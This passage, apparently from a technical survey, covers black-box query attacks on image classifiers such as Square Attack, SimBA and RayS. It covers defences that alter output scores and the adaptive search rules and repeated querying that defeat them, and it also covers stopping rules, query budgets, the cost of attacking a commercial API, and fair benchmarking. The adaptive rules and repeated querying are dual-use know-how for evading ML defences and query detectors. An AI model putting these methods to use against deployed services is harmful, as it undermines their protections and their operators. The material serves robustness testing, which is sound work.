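With the wider range, the smallest factor in 100 queries is about 10 on average. If the true logit margin is M, the search may then have stored a loss of 10M. A candidate whose margin is 10% smaller is accepted only if its factor is below 11.1, which happens with probability 1.06%. A candidate whose margin is 10% larger has a 0.86% chance of being accepted. The search therefore rejects nearly every candidate, and a candidate's quality has little effect on whether it is accepted.

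On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Square Attack had fooled the model on 44.5% of the images after 1,000 queries and still only 44.5% after 5,000. The paper treats this flat curve as evidence of genuine robustness, but a search that had stalled would produce the same curve even on a model that is easy to fool.

### Score curves that point the wrong way

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defence, AAA, that alters scores by a fixed rule instead of at random. AAA divides the logit margin into intervals, usually 6 wide, and reverses the margin within each one. In the interval from 0 to 6, the linear version returns 6 minus the true margin. An image with a margin of 5 appears to have a margin of 1, while an image with a margin of 2, which is much closer to being misclassified, appears to have a margin of 4. A smoother version, AAA-sine, reverses the margin in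 only part of each interval.

AAA also adjusts the logits to improve calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence. The calibration error in the next table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

AAA kept 80.59% accuracy on a WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10 under Square Attack with 2,500 queries and an l∞ limit of 8/255. Adversarial training, the best earlier defence in the comparison, kept 67.44%. *Random Logit Scaling* compares several defences on a ResNet-18 with a looser limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. "Still correct" is the share of initially correct images that the model classifies correctly after Square Attack.

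| Defence | Still correct | Clean accuracy, change in points | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 2.7% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 10% | −0.8 | 3.0% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 21% | −3.4 | 4.5% |
| AAA-sine | 54% | not given | 2.2% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40% | 0 | 4.0% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 57% | 0 | 4.5% |

The ResNet-18 classified 95.53% of clean images correctly, and 57% of those were still correct, so its robust accuracy was about 54%. Javeri and colleagues found that AAA-sine lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points on their own ResNet-18. *Random Logit Scaling* reports a similar ranking on an ImageNet ResNet-50, where 14% and 25% were still correct with the two levels of input noise, 43% with AAA-sine and 51% with the wider random scaling.

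The wider scaling has a calibration error of 4.5%, almost exactly the model's error rate on clean images. A model that assigned nearly 100% confidence to every prediction, right or wrong, would have about the same calibration error. Users of such a service learn little more from the probabilities than from the label.

### A curve that misleads in both directions

Because AAA's linear curve is reversed throughout each interval, an attacker who knows about it can simply prefer higher losses. *Dashed Line Defense* (DLD) is designed to mislead both kinds of search. It splits each interval into narrow strips that alternate between two branches. On one branch the returned margin falls as the true margin falls, and on the other it rises. These are the returned values with the paper's settings:

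| True margin | AAA-linear returns | DLD returns |
|---|---|---|
| 5.10 | 0.90 | 5.37 |
| 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 4.90 | 1.10 | 5.23 |
| 4.75 | 1.25 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 |

With DLD, an ordinary search at 5.10 accepts the image at 5.00 because its loss appears to drop to 0.30. It then rejects all the better images in the table. A search for higher losses gets stuck at 5.10 because its returned loss, 5.37, is higher than any of the values below it.

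The paper proves that this trap is hard to escape if the search starts with a margin of at least τ, the interval width, and no move changes the margin by more than c. For a version that picks the useful branch at random with probability p, the chance of success is at most

> p^⌊(τ − c)/c⌋

even with unlimited queries. (The brackets mean rounding down.) With p = ½ and τ = 6, the bound is 0.05% for c = 0.5 but 50% for c = 3. Large moves can therefore jump over the trap, which probably explains why Square Attack still fools some defended models.

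An attacker can exploit the random version by querying the same image until both possible answers appear, then using the larger one, which always falls as the image improves. The paper gives an average of five queries for this when p = ½, but the correct average is three, because the first answer takes one query and the other takes two more on average. The recommended version is deterministic, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

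DLD never changes the label, but it can change the confidence a lot. If only two classes are plausible, a margin of 5 corresponds to 99% confidence. DLD replaces it with a margin of 0.30, which corresponds to 57%. The paper doesn't report a calibration error.

### Scores chosen to disagree with the true gradient

Javeri and colleagues' gradient confusion defence (GCD) is also deterministic. For each image, it uses how the logits respond to each pixel to compute new class probabilities whose implied loss gradient points as far away as possible from the true one. It keeps the top label the same and is designed to keep the total change in the probabilities below 0.5.

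If the true and the implied gradients differ by an angle θ, a very small step in a random direction will appear to help when it hurts, or the reverse, with probability θ/180°. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the mean angle was about 25° to 28°, which corresponds to an error rate of 14% to 16%. That is lower than the 36% in the noise example, but querying an image again can't correct these errors.

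The angle alone is unlikely to explain the protection. If the gradient is 26° off, a step directly against it still makes 90% of the progress of a correct step. On CIFAR-10, the successful attacks took only 11 queries on average, so the search may instead get stuck early, after accepting an image whose returned loss is far too low.

These are the shares still correct after Square Attack with up to 1,000 queries and an l∞ limit of 0.05:

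| Model | No defence | AAA-sine | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.6% | 56.6% | 69.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 2.1% | 73.3% | 66.2% |

GCD also worked well against SignHunter. With GCD, the ResNet-18 still classified 85.5% of its images correctly, and an ImageNet ResNet-50 still classified 79.8% correctly. On the transformer, though, AAA-sine did better than GCD against both attacks.

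GCD doesn't reduce clean accuracy, but it makes each prediction take about 15% longer and distorts the scores more than competing defenses do. The absolute changes in the class probabilities add up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.28 for AAA. This average also exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, probably because GCD rescales the probabilities after solving for them. Javeri and colleagues don't report a calibration error.

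### When the attacker changes the acceptance rule

AAA, random scaling, DLD and GCD leave the network unchanged, so all its adversarial images still exist. The main objection to these defences is that they may stop one acceptance rule from working without making the model more robust, a problem related to gradient masking. *Dashed Line Defense* tests this by running Square Attack with four acceptance rules. The table shows the share of images that an ImageNet WideResNet-50 still classifies correctly, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries.

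| Acceptance rule | No defence | Input noise, ν = 0.02 | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower losses only | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Worse candidates half the time | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| Switch direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |

The last rule accepts lower losses until 23 candidates in a row have failed, then accepts higher losses until it gets stuck again. Against AAA-linear, it reduced the share of images still classified correctly from 73.4% to 22.2%. *Random Logit Scaling* tried a similar rule against AAA-sine on its CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and raised the success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the mean number of queries per successful attack rose from 115 to 2,946.

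DLD has the highest worst-case accuracy in the table, 60.9% under annealing. But annealing is a weak attack here, since accuracy under it was still 58.1% without a defence. At its starting temperature of 25, it accepts a rise of 6 in the loss with a probability of 79%, so the scores at first have little effect on the search. On the paper's other two networks, too, accuracy under annealing was only three to five points higher with DLD than with no defence. DLD's worst case therefore shows roughly how it holds up against an almost blind search, and a better-adapted rule might reduce its accuracy much further.

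Javeri and colleagues tried two adapted attacks on the ViT-B/16, one that averages ten outputs per image and one that switches direction when stuck. They report the higher of the two success rates as each defense's worst case: 30.1% for GCD, 36.2% for random scaling and 40.5% for AAA-sine. This leaves out the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded against GCD on 33.8% of the images in the main test. Including it reduces GCD's lead over random scaling from about six percentage points to at most about two, if the figure for random scaling stays at 36.2%.

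Averaging should take many queries to work against random scaling. By the earlier formula, telling apart two margins that differ by 10% takes about 150 queries of each image with the narrower range and 180 with the wider one. In the paper's tests on a ResNet-18, Square Attack with the wider range succeeded on 36.3% of the images with one query per candidate and 42.5% with ten. A separate test with 25 queries per candidate gave 75.7%, a suspiciously large increase, so the two tests may have differed in some other way. Against input noise with ν = 0.01, the success rates with one, ten and 25 queries per candidate were 56.8%, 82.7% and 97.0%.

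Those tests also leave out a simpler attack, one whose loss uses the ratios between logit gaps. Random scaling multiplies every gap by the same factor, so these ratios don't change and the attack might not need to average. A convincing test of random scaling would have to include such an attack.

Chen, Huang and colleagues concede that AAA doesn't improve worst-case robustness, meaning the absence of any adversarial image within the norm limit. They argue that stopping attackers who see only scores is a separate goal that a service can pursue without hurting its users. *Random Logit Scaling* also offers no guarantee. It accepts that enough repeated queries could cancel its randomness, but notes that repeating them increases the number of queries an attack needs. These are reasonable answers for someone who runs a service and wants fewer successful attacks, but they don't help someone who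 wants to know how robust the model is.

Even for a service, altering the scores protects only against attackers who keep using them. Random scaling, DLD and GCD preserve the label, so a label-only search such as RayS would get the same answers with or without them. A tester with access to the system should attack the network with both the original and the altered scores. The attack on the original scores tests the network itself, and the attack on the altered scores shows how much the defence hinders that particular search.

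### Detecting repeated queries

A service can also check the queries themselves for signs of an attack, since a local search can send hundreds or thousands of near-copies of one picture. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* describes detectors that store information about past queries and look for this pattern. Ordinary users also send similar images, such as consecutive video frames, so the service has to decide how much repetition is suspicious.

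*Dashed Line Defense* treats detection as a separate kind of protection, because detection limits how many queries an attacker can make but leaves the scores unchanged. Detection and noisy scores can reinforce each other. Noise forces an attacker to query the same images repeatedly, and *Random Logit Scaling* notes that this makes an attack easier to detect.

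## When to stop, and how many queries to allow

A run should end when the model errs, but the tester also has to decide when to give up on an image. These are the usual stopping rules:

| Rule | The run ends when | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Success | the model errs | Saves queries, but the final image may only just fool the model |
| Query cap | no queries remain | Counts slow successes as failures |
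| Norm limit | another step would exceed ε | Saves queries if the search can't undo its moves, but cuts short a search that can |
| Moves exhausted | no untried move remains | Proves a local optimum only if the current image stayed the same throughout |
| No improvement | the loss hasn't fallen for a set number of queries | Saves queries on stalled runs, but loses some late successes |

Searches rarely try every possible move on a large image. SimBA has 150,528 single-pixel directions on a 224 × 224 image, so trying them all takes at least that many queries. Even then, the final image might not be a local optimum, because SimBA tries each direction only once and the image changes along the way.

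When a run fails, the picture may still have an adversarial version within the norm limit. Testers should record which rule ended each run, because more queries may help a run that hit the query cap but not a SimBA run that reached its norm limit.

### Stopping at the first error, or going on

Square Attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, which keeps the query count low. This is enough for measuring robust accuracy, where any misclassification within the query limit counts as a success, however narrow. But a final margin of −0.001 is fragile, because saving the image as an ordinary image file rounds each value to a multiple of 1/255, which changes it by up to 0.002 and may restore the correct label. The tester can query the saved file to check, or continue the search until the margin falls below, say, −0.2.

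To find a smaller perturbation after the first error, the search has to change its acceptance rule and accept images that are closer to the original and still misclassified, as a label-only attack does. A binary search along the straight line back to the original takes the fewest queries, about seven for a precision of 1%. Undoing individual changes may reduce the perturbation further. The tester should report the queries up to the first error separately from those used afterwards.

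The first misclassification doesn't always count as a success. SimBA doesn't limit the norm of its perturbation, so when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared it with Square Attack, they counted an attack as a failure if SimBA's final perturbation exceeded the norm limit. Stopping SimBA once it passed the limit would have saved queries without lowering its success rate, because its perturbation almost never gets shorter again.

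### When one limit makes another irrelevant

With steps of 0.2, SimBA reaches an l2 limit of 5 after 625 accepted steps. Guo and colleagues report 1.4 to 1.5 queries per accepted step, which gives a total of about 900. With single pixels, useless directions raise the average to about 2.2 queries per accepted step, for a total of about 1,400. In both cases a cap of 10,000 queries probably never takes effect, so raising it to 100,000 would change nothing.

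A smaller step makes use of the larger budget. If R is the l2 limit, B the query budget and k the number of queries per accepted step, the search reaches both limits at about the same time when

> step size = R · √(k / B)

With R = 5 and k = 1.5, this gives a step size of 0.19 for 1,000 queries and 0.06 for 10,000. The value of k probably rises during a run as fewer directions help, so a slightly larger step is safer. Guo and colleagues suggest adapting the step size to best use both limits, but leave this to future work.

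A tighter norm limit also makes a given query cap more restrictive. Moon and colleagues ran the Parsimonious attack on Inception v3 with the same cap of 10,000 queries and three l∞ limits:

| l∞ limit | Success rate | Median queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.5% | 237 | 722 |
| 0.03 | 95.9% | 420 | 1,129 |
| 0.01 | 81.3% | 1,249 | 2,141 |

White-box PGD found adversarial versions within the limit for most of the pictures on which the search failed at 0.01. The search would probably have found some of these with more queries, though some runs may have been stuck at local optima.

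In Square Attack, the cap even affects the moves, because the attack rescales its schedule of square sizes to the planned budget. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) still uses this design. These are the sides of the squares on a 224-pixel image in two runs with different plans:

| Query | Run planned for 1,000 queries | Run planned for 10,000 queries |
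|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 pixels | 35 pixels |
| 150 | 13 pixels | 25 pixels |
| 500 | 6 pixels | 18 pixels |
| 900 | 3 pixels | 18 pixels |

The first 1,000 queries of the longer run therefore don't show how well a 1,000-query attack would do. A tester also can't extend the shorter run to 10,000 queries, since it would use the remaining 9,000 on 3-pixel squares. Simulated annealing has the same problem if its cooling schedule depends on the query budget, but SimBA and SignHunter don't, because their next move doesn't depend on how many queries remain.

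### Why a few images take so many queries

Query counts are usually right-skewed, with most images needing few queries and a small number needing very many. Some skew would occur even if all images were equally difficult, because some runs would need many queries by chance. If every query had the same chance of success, the median would be about 69% of the mean.

Differences between images widen the gap between the mean and median query counts much more. Suppose half the images take 20 queries on average and the other half 2,000, with a constant chance of success per query in each half. The overall mean is 1,010, but the median is 68. The chance of success also changes during a real run. As the perturbation improves, fewer moves help, so each further improvement tends to take more queries.

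In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) measured how much the number of queries varied between images in targeted attacks with NES, which estimates gradients. On ImageNet, the tenth of the images that needed the fewest queries took an average of 1,522, compared with 14,828 for the whole set. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 51 and 933.

Some attacks show little skew. In Guo and colleagues' targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, SimBA took a mean of 322 queries and a median of 297. Luck has less effect on a run that needs a few hundred small steps, because good and bad draws tend to cancel out. A low query cap can also hide the skew by cutting off the slowest runs.

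### Setting a cap from a pilot run

A pilot run on a small sample shows how many more attacks would succeed with a higher cap. The pilot has to allow more queries than any cap you are considering, since a pilot that stops at 1,000 queries can't show which attacks would succeed at 3,000.

Suppose a tester attacks 200 images with up to 10,000 queries each and records when each attack succeeds. An attack stops once it succeeds, so the number of queries added by raising the cap depends on how many attacks have not yet succeeded. The calculation below assumes that the successes in each interval come, on average, halfway through it.

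| Queries per image | Total successes | Extra successes | Extra queries | Extra successes per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 250 | 90 | 90 | 38,750 | 2.32 |
| 250 to 500 | 110 | 20 | 25,000 | 0.80 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 124 | 14 | 41,500 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 to 2,500 | 136 | 12 | 105,000 | 0.11 |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | 142 | 6 | 152,500 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 145 | 3 | 282,500 | 0.01 |

For example, between 1,000 and 2,500 queries, the attack keeps failing on 64 images and uses 1,500 queries on each, or 96,000. It succeeds on 12 others, using 750 queries on each, or 9,000, for a total of 105,000.

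A tester who wants at least 0.1 extra successes per thousand queries would set the cap at 2,500. This uses a third of the pilot's 645,250 queries and finds 136 of the 145 successes. But the success rate falls from 72.5% to 68%, which would make the model look more robust. Someone who only wants adversarial images can accept that. For a published robustness figure, the extra queries are probably worthwhile, or the tester should at least publish the whole curve.

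The last rows of such a table are imprecise, since three late successes in a sample of 200 could easily have been one or eight. The pilot has to use the same norm limit and attack as the main test. If the attack is Square Attack, the tester should repeat the pilot with the schedule planned for the chosen cap.

Doubling a cap can help much more than in this example. When Suya and colleagues raised the limit of AutoZOOM, another gradient estimator, from its default of 2,000 queries to 4,000, the attack found 17.2% more adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 25.4% more on MNIST. Their test was difficult because the target was the class the model considered least likely. For many images, the default limit evidently ended the attack while it was still making progress.

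### Giving up on a run that has stalled

A no-improvement rule gives each image its own cap. It can save many queries when some runs stall early, but it also stops runs that are merely unlucky. If one move in 1,000 would help, a random search has an 82% chance of making 200 queries without finding one. The chance is still 37% for 1,000 queries and 8% for 2,500.

The tester can check such a rule against the pilot's logs without sending any more queries. For each success, find the longest wait between improvements. If the wait is longer than the proposed limit, the rule would have lost that success. Continuing the invented pilot, suppose the logs give these results:

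| Queries without improvement before stopping | Successes kept | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 115 | 89,500 |
| 1,000 | 139 | 272,500 |
| 2,500 | 144 | 450,500 |
| No such rule | 145 | 645,250 |

The tester should compare the rule with an ordinary cap that uses the same total number of queries. A cap of 500 finds 110 successes with 63,750 queries, and a cap of 1,000 finds 124 with 105,250. By interpolation, a cap that used 89,500 queries, as the 200-query rule does, would find about 119, so that rule does worse than a plain cap. The 2,500-query rule finds about one more success than the roughly 143 expected from a cap with the same total, but a difference of one image could be chance.

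For Square Attack, the limit also has to suit the schedule for shrinking the squares. In a run planned for 10,000 queries, the squares stay 18 pixels wide from query 200 to query 1,000. A search that gets stuck at this size may improve again once the squares shrink to 13 pixels, but a 500-query rule could end the run before that happens.

Alternatively, the tester could extrapolate the loss. Suppose the margin is 0.30, it fell by 0.02 over the last 1,000 queries, and 4,000 queries remain. At that rate the run needs another 15,000 queries, so the tester could stop it. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined several images that needed many queries and found that the loss fell gradually, with few large drops from single squares. That makes extrapolation plausible for their undefended ResNet-50, but they didn't test it as a stopping rule. It would be a poor choice against defences that alter the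 scores.

When a run stalls, a tester could restart or try larger moves instead of stopping. The adaptive attack in *Dashed Line Defense* similarly switches direction when it stalls.

### Dividing a fixed number of queries

With a fixed total number of queries, a tester can attack more images, give each one a longer run, or restart failed runs. Attacking more images gives a more precise estimate of the success rate. Longer runs and restarts find adversarial images that a single short run would miss.

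In the invented pilot, the attack used an average of 526 queries per image with a cap of 1,000 and 3,226 with a cap of 10,000. A million queries would cover about 1,900 images with the lower cap or 310 with the higher one. The expected success rates, with 95% confidence intervals, are 62% ± 2 points and 72.5% ± 5 points. The lower cap gives a more precise estimate, but only of success within 1,000 queries, so testing more images would not bring it up to 72.5%.

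Whether to extend a run or restart it depends on when successes tend to come. Suppose that on one image, a run has a 20% chance of success within 500 queries, 30% within 2,000 and 35% within 10,000. These are the chances with 10,000 queries in total, by the restart formula:

| Division | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 run of 10,000 | 35% |
| 5 runs of 2,000 | 83% |
| 20 runs of 500 | 99% |

Short runs do better here because most successful runs succeed early. On an image that always takes at least 3,000 queries, both sets of short runs would fail every time. The tester could take 50 images on which a first run failed, restart the attack on half of them, and continue it on the other half with the same number of extra queries. The tester could then use whichever option succeeded more often for the remaining images. With Square Attack, continuing requires a new run with a longer schedule.

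Changing the search method can matter more than either option. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with early defences, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, using an l∞ limit of 0.3. One run of white-box PGD left robust accuracy at 62.4% and 70.6% respectively, and 10,000 restarts reduced it to 4.1% and 5.0%. A single run of Square Attack with up to 20,000 queries left it at 6.1% and 2.6%.

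#### Easy images first

An attacker who needs only a few adversarial images can also start with the images that are easiest to attack. Suya, Evans and Tian proposed this in *Adversaries Don’t Care About Averages* because query counts vary so much between images. A batch of successes can then take far fewer queries per image than the overall average.

Suya and colleagues tested the idea on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 1,000 images. They first used surrogate models to make one adversarial candidate per image and queried each candidate once, which produced 101 successes. They then ranked the remaining images by the target's loss on these candidates, which needed no additional queries, and ran AutoZOOM on the images with the lowest loss first. The next 100 successes took 6,229 queries, compared with 301,635 when they attacked the images in random order.

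Attacking all 1,000 images took about 1.66 million queries and succeeded on 65.3% of them. The 347 failures each used the full limit of 4,000 queries, which adds up to about 1.39 million, or 84% of the total. Suya and colleagues ran this attack with a gradient estimator, but ranking images by starting loss should also help a local search, because a loss that starts low has less far to fall.

A tester can use the same trick to show quickly that a defence is breakable. Measuring robust accuracy, however, requires a random sample and a full attempt on every image in it, because the easiest 100 images aren't representative of the rest.

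### Customary budgets

Older papers mostly used caps of 10,000, 20,000 or 100,000 queries. Recent ones vary more:

| Work | Year | Test | Queries allowed per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 2019 | ImageNet, untargeted | up to 20,000 |
| Guo and colleagues | 2019 | ImageNet, targeted | up to 60,000 |
| Moon and colleagues | 2019 | ImageNet, untargeted | 10,000 |
| Moon and colleagues | 2019 | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 20,000 |
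| Moon and colleagues | 2019 | ImageNet, targeted | 100,000 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | 2019 | ImageNet, untargeted | 10,000 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | 2019 | ImageNet, targeted | 60,000 (l2) or 100,000 (l∞) |
| *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* | 2025 | ImageNet, targeted | 100,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | Search inside a diffusion model | 60, 360 or 720 |
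| Javeri and colleagues | 2026 | Altered scores | 1,000 |
| *Dashed Line Defense* | 2026 | Altered scores | 2,500 |
| *Random Logit Scaling* | 2026 | Altered scores | up to 10,000 |
| Duwe and colleagues | 2026 | Label-only | 30,000 |

The older caps were mostly set by custom. Moon and colleagues took their cap of 10,000 queries from the paper that introduced Bandits, and Andriushchenko and colleagues call it standard. A shared cap makes results easier to compare, but it wasn't chosen by measuring when attacks stop making progress. Targeted attacks need larger budgets, and the original NES paper allowed a million queries. For their targeted l2 attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested only 200 images instead of 1,000, because the lower success rate made the runs take more computation.

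The smaller query budgets in recent work suit attacks on a service that limits or monitors its users. *Random Logit Scaling* notes that strong score-based attacks may need only dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. A cap of 1,000 is therefore generous for Square Attack on an undefended network but tight for many label-only attacks. Tests under that cap also show little about whether a defence that slows the search would stop an attacker who keeps querying.

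*Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) reports results for several query budgets per user rather than choosing a single cap. It studies users who perturb their own images to correct a platform's harmful predictions, and compares users who act alone with a group that pools its queries. The lone users run a targeted Square Attack.

Papers also count different things. Guo and colleagues capped SimBA at 10,000 rounds for untargeted attacks and 30,000 for targeted ones. A round can take two queries, so the table lists twice these numbers. Suya and colleagues give 10,000 queries as their ImageNet limit, but their averages range from 14,430 to 42,310 queries per image. An average can't exceed the cap, so the real limit must have been higher or counted something other than queries. *Test-Time Collective Action* guards against such errors with a simple counter on the classifier's predict function. It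 makes sense to count images instead of calls, since one call may contain a whole batch.

### What a budget costs

If a share s of the images fool the model after an average of m queries, and the rest use the full budget B, the expected cost per image is

> cost = price per query × [s · m + (1 − s) · B]

At Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per thousand images, these are the largest possible bills for a test on 1,000 images:

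| Cap | Per image | For 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.50 | $1,500 |
| 10,000 | $15 | $15,000 |
| 100,000 | $150 | $150,000 |

The amounts change in proportion to the price, so a tester should use the service's current price. Guo and colleagues compared SimBA with only one other attack on Google's service, because some others might have cost $150 per image. SimBA's 50 runs, of up to 5,000 queries each, could cost at most $375 in total.

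The actual bill depends mainly on how many attacks fail. Square Attack averaged 73 queries on an undefended ResNet-50, with no failures, so attacking 1,000 images would cost about $110. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 52% of the Parsimonious attack's runs reached the 20,000-query cap without succeeding. Counting those failures, the attack averages about 11,000 queries per image, so 1,000 images would cost about $16,500, with 95% of that spent on failed runs. Halving the cap would save almost half the money but lose any successes that take between 10,000 and 20,000 queries.

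The same prices apply to the pilot. Between 1,000 and 2,500 queries, each extra success took 8,750 queries, or about $13. Between 5,000 and 10,000, each took about 94,000 queries, or $141.

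## Comparing searches and reading a failed one

Papers usually report an attack's success rate and its average number of queries, and most average over successful runs only. Failing on hard images can therefore lower an attack's average, because its longest runs are not counted. In the invented pilot on 200 images, the attack succeeded on 145 within 10,000 queries, with an average of 657 queries per success. With a cap of 1,000 queries, the same attack succeeded on only 124 images, but its average fell to 236.

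### Three averages from the same runs

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 on ImageNet with an l2 limit of 5 and up to 10,000 queries. SimBA-DCT has the better average if only successes count, and Square Attack has the better one by two other measures:

| Measure | SimBA-DCT | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 35.5% | 7.1% |
| Mean queries, successes only | 651 | 1,100 |
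| Mean queries, each failure counted as 10,000 | 3,970 | 1,730 |
| Mean queries, images that all compared attacks solved | 647 | 352 |

The first mean compares the attacks fairly only if both solve roughly the same images. Here Square Attack solved many that SimBA-DCT didn't, and those images took a lot of queries.

The second mean includes the failures. If f is the failure rate, m the mean over successes and B the cost of a failure, then

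> mean over all images = (1 − f) · m + f · B

For SimBA-DCT this mean is 0.645 × 651 + 0.355 × 10,000, or about 3,970 queries. The result depends heavily on B, and Square Attack has the lower mean only if a failure is counted as more than about 2,120 queries. SimBA-DCT reaches its norm limit after roughly 900. A tester who stopped it there would use about 740 queries per image, less than half as many as with Square Attack, but would still have no adversarial image for over a third of the pictures. The mean is therefore useful to someone who pays for queries, but the failure rate matters more for measuring robustness.

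The third mean covers only the images that SimBA-DCT, Square Attack and a third attack, Bandits, all solved. This allows a comparison of speed on identical images, but only on those that even the weakest attack could solve. Square Attack's other successes took between 1,900 and 2,800 queries on average, depending on how many images all three attacks solved. Adding a weak attack can also change the other attacks' averages, because it shrinks the shared set.

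Averaging only over successes can also make Square Attack look more efficient than it is. In targeted l2 attacks on 200 images, with up to 60,000 queries each, its successful attacks took a mean of 19,794 queries, compared with 20,489 for Bandits and 30,576 for SimBA-DCT. But it failed on 33.5% of the images, compared with 24.5% for Bandits and 25.5% for SimBA-DCT. If each failure is counted as 60,000 queries, the means are about 30,200 for Bandits, 33,300 for Square Attack and 38,100 for SimBA-DCT.

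### Success curves

A success curve shows the share of images on which an attack has fooled the model after each number of queries. It includes every image and needs no assumption about how many queries to count for a failed attack, so testers should publish it whenever they can.

If a paper doesn't plot success rate against queries, one point on that curve can be calculated from its overall success rate and the median query count of its successful attacks. SimBA-DCT succeeded on 64.5% of the Inception v3 images with a median of 564 queries, so it had fooled half of that share, or about 32% of all images, after 564 queries. Square Attack's median was 385 queries, by which point it had fooled about 46%. If an attack succeeds on more than half of the images, a tester can also report the median over all images, counting each failure as slower than any success.

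Curves can cross, so the better attack can depend on the budget. These results are for untargeted l∞ attacks on the same network, with a limit of 0.05. The two CMA attacks are population-based searches of the kind described earlier.

| Attack | Failure rate | Median, successes | Mean, successes | Mean, failures counted as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 218 | 957 | 1,264 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 237 | 722 | 861 |
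| CMA-ES | 0.8% | 259 | 630 | 705 |
| Diagonal CMA | 2.3% | 20 | 424 | 644 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 95 | 471 | 566 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 24 | 197 | 226 |

Diagonal CMA has the lowest median query count but more than twice Square Attack's mean, so it is about as fast on easy images and much slower on hard ones. On this network, Square Attack's success rate between 100 and 1,000 queries was more than ten percentage points above every other attack's. Andriushchenko and colleagues took the Parsimonious and CMA figures from the original papers, which used other samples of images, so the small differences in the table mean little.

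### A checklist for fair comparisons

Two attacks are comparable only if the tester keeps the following the same:

- Images. Every attack should run on the same pictures, and only on those that the model classifies correctly at the start. The published code for Bandits skipped a preprocessing step when it checked which images were correct, so it chose the wrong set. When Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed this, its failure rate on a VGG-16 was 2.0%, instead of the 8.4% in the original paper.
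- Norm limit. Apply it to every final image, including SimBA's.
- Loss. To compare the moves of two attacks, such as SimBA and Square Attack, run both with the same loss.
- Tuning. Give every attack the same number of trial runs, on images outside the test set. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a grid search for SimBA and Bandits on MNIST, but used the same initial square size for Square Attack on all three ImageNet networks.
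- Query count. Include the starting image, the probes of a gradient estimator, the steps of a binary search and any repeated measurements.
- Seeds. Run each random attack several times and report the spread.

Results tend to vary more between seeds on robust models. Over ten seeds, Square Attack's mean on an undefended ResNet-50 was 72 queries, with a standard deviation of 2. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the mean was 299, with a standard deviation of 47. A difference of 30 queries would be convincing on the first network but not on the second.

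The sample of images also adds uncertainty. A success rate of 93% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.6 points with 1,000 images and ±5 points with 100. Comparing two attacks image by image shows more clearly whether one is better. Suppose attack A solves 940 of 1,000 images and attack B solves 930. If A solves every image that B does and ten more, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference (p ≈ 0.002). If A alone solves 60 and B alone solves 50, the difference could easily be chance.

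### Equal access, and a baseline without search

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found that researchers often compare a new attack with others that are given less information. For example, ODS-RGF uses surrogate models to choose its probes, but its developers compared it with a Square Attack that had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. For each picture, they first used the surrogates to make an adversarial image and tried it on the target. They then ran Square Attack only on the pictures where this failed.

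| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after surrogates | yes | 100% | 117 |

The supposedly weaker attack needs less than a tenth of the queries when access is equal. Most of the gain probably comes from the surrogates rather than the search. If the remaining pictures took about 2,317 queries each, as in the plain attack, only about 5% of all pictures needed a search.

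An attack that uses less information is always a fair baseline, and a score-based attack that loses to a label-only one is using the scores badly. Suya and colleagues also tested targeted attacks on a model that returns only the top class and its score. Their adaptation of Square Attack beat the previous best attack for this setting, but mostly did worse than SignFlip, a label-only attack that ignores the score.

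The success rate of the first query is also a useful baseline. In one test on Inception v3, Square Attack's starting pattern alone fooled the model on about 35% of the images, before any search. If an attack had a 60% success rate in that test, its search would have fooled the model on another 25% of the images, which is 38% of the 65% that the starting pattern left unsolved.

Ranking attacks by running time instead of queries can also reverse their order. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with a label-only attack that uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past answers to choose the next query. The Bayesian attack succeeded more often for the same number of queries, up to 1,000, but RayS succeeded much more often in the same computing time. Queries are the better measure if a service charges for them, but time may matter more to a tester who has the model on their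 own machine.

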